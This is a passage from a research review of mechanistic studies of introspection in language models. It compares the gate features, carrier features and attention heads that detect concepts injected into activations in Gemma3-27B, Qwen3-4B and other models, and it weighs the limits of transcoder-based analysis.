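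In this example, each carrier contributes part of the signal rather than serving as a backup for the others. The answer's margin is large enough that removing any one carrier doesn't change the answer. Processing does converge at the gate, but most of the computation that detects the injection happens before it.

In Gemma3-27B, even the reading at the gate is less decisive than in the example. The activity of feature 9959 correlates strongly and negatively with injection strength (−0.85) but only weakly with detection (−0.23). A probe on this feature could therefore measure injection strength well without reliably predicting what the model will say.

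### Other models and tasks

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that attention heads play an important role in three other models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They injected a concept at one of ten token positions and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, affected whether the model reported a position. One or two heads in a later layer, which they call router heads, helped select which position it reported.

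They then patched in gate-head outputs from an injection at one position and router-head outputs from an injection at another. Qwen3-4B's answer matched the router-head injection position in 38.0% of trials and the gate-head injection position in 2.9%. The other two models gave similar results.

This is consistent with the findings in Gemma3-27B. In the position task, attention has to move information from the injected token to the answer, so some heads must matter. Zou and colleagues selected 32 heads across several layers as a group, whereas Macar and colleagues replaced one attention layer at a time, which could miss heads in different layers that compensate for one another. Zou and colleagues did not study the MLPs, so their models might also have something like the carriers.

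### Injected and natural states

The circuit may also respond to anything unusual, rather than to injections in particular. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected into its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections when the only alternative was "no intervention". Even with a third option for manipulation through the text, they couldn't reliably distinguish it from injection.

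Gemma-3-27B largely passed the simpler test and failed the one with three options. The gates might therefore respond to unusual states in general. Recording the gates' activity during the obsession prompts would test this. If it fell as it does after an injection, the circuit would not be specific to injections.

Macar and colleagues ran another experiment that bears on Lindsey's question of whether there is one general mechanism or several narrow ones. They trained a constant vector that, when added to Gemma3-27B, raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without causing false alarms. With the same vector added, the model recognised replies that the researchers had written for it less often (16.1% of the time, down from 36.3%). This favours narrow mechanisms, but only weakly, because the vector also made the model's replies shorter and more assertive.

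With the vector in place, feature 9959 was suppressed, and features in layers 58 to 61 contributed more to the answer. A gate's importance can therefore change with the model's state, even when the task stays the same.

### Whether sparse features are the right units

Zou and colleagues object that transcoder features may not match the model's own computation. The objection matters most for the number of carriers, which depends on the size of the transcoders as well as on the model. The 441,000 carriers are about 7% of the about 6.3 million features in the transcoders for layers 38 to 61.

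The objection also affects the comparison with the base model, the version of Gemma3-27B before its training as an assistant. The base model reports injections about as often with an injection as without one, and feature 9959 shows its usual pattern much less clearly in that model. But Macar and colleagues analysed both versions with transcoders trained on the assistant, so part of the difference in the feature's pattern may come from the transcoders fitting the base model poorly.

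The evidence for layer 45 is more secure, because replacing a whole MLP's output doesn't require a transcoder. Using that test, the researchers found the same important layer when they injected concepts at layer 29 instead of 37, and they found no comparable layer in the base model. To check the carriers, a researcher could repeat the analysis with transcoders of different sizes, or replace the outputs of several early MLPs together and measure how far the gates recover.
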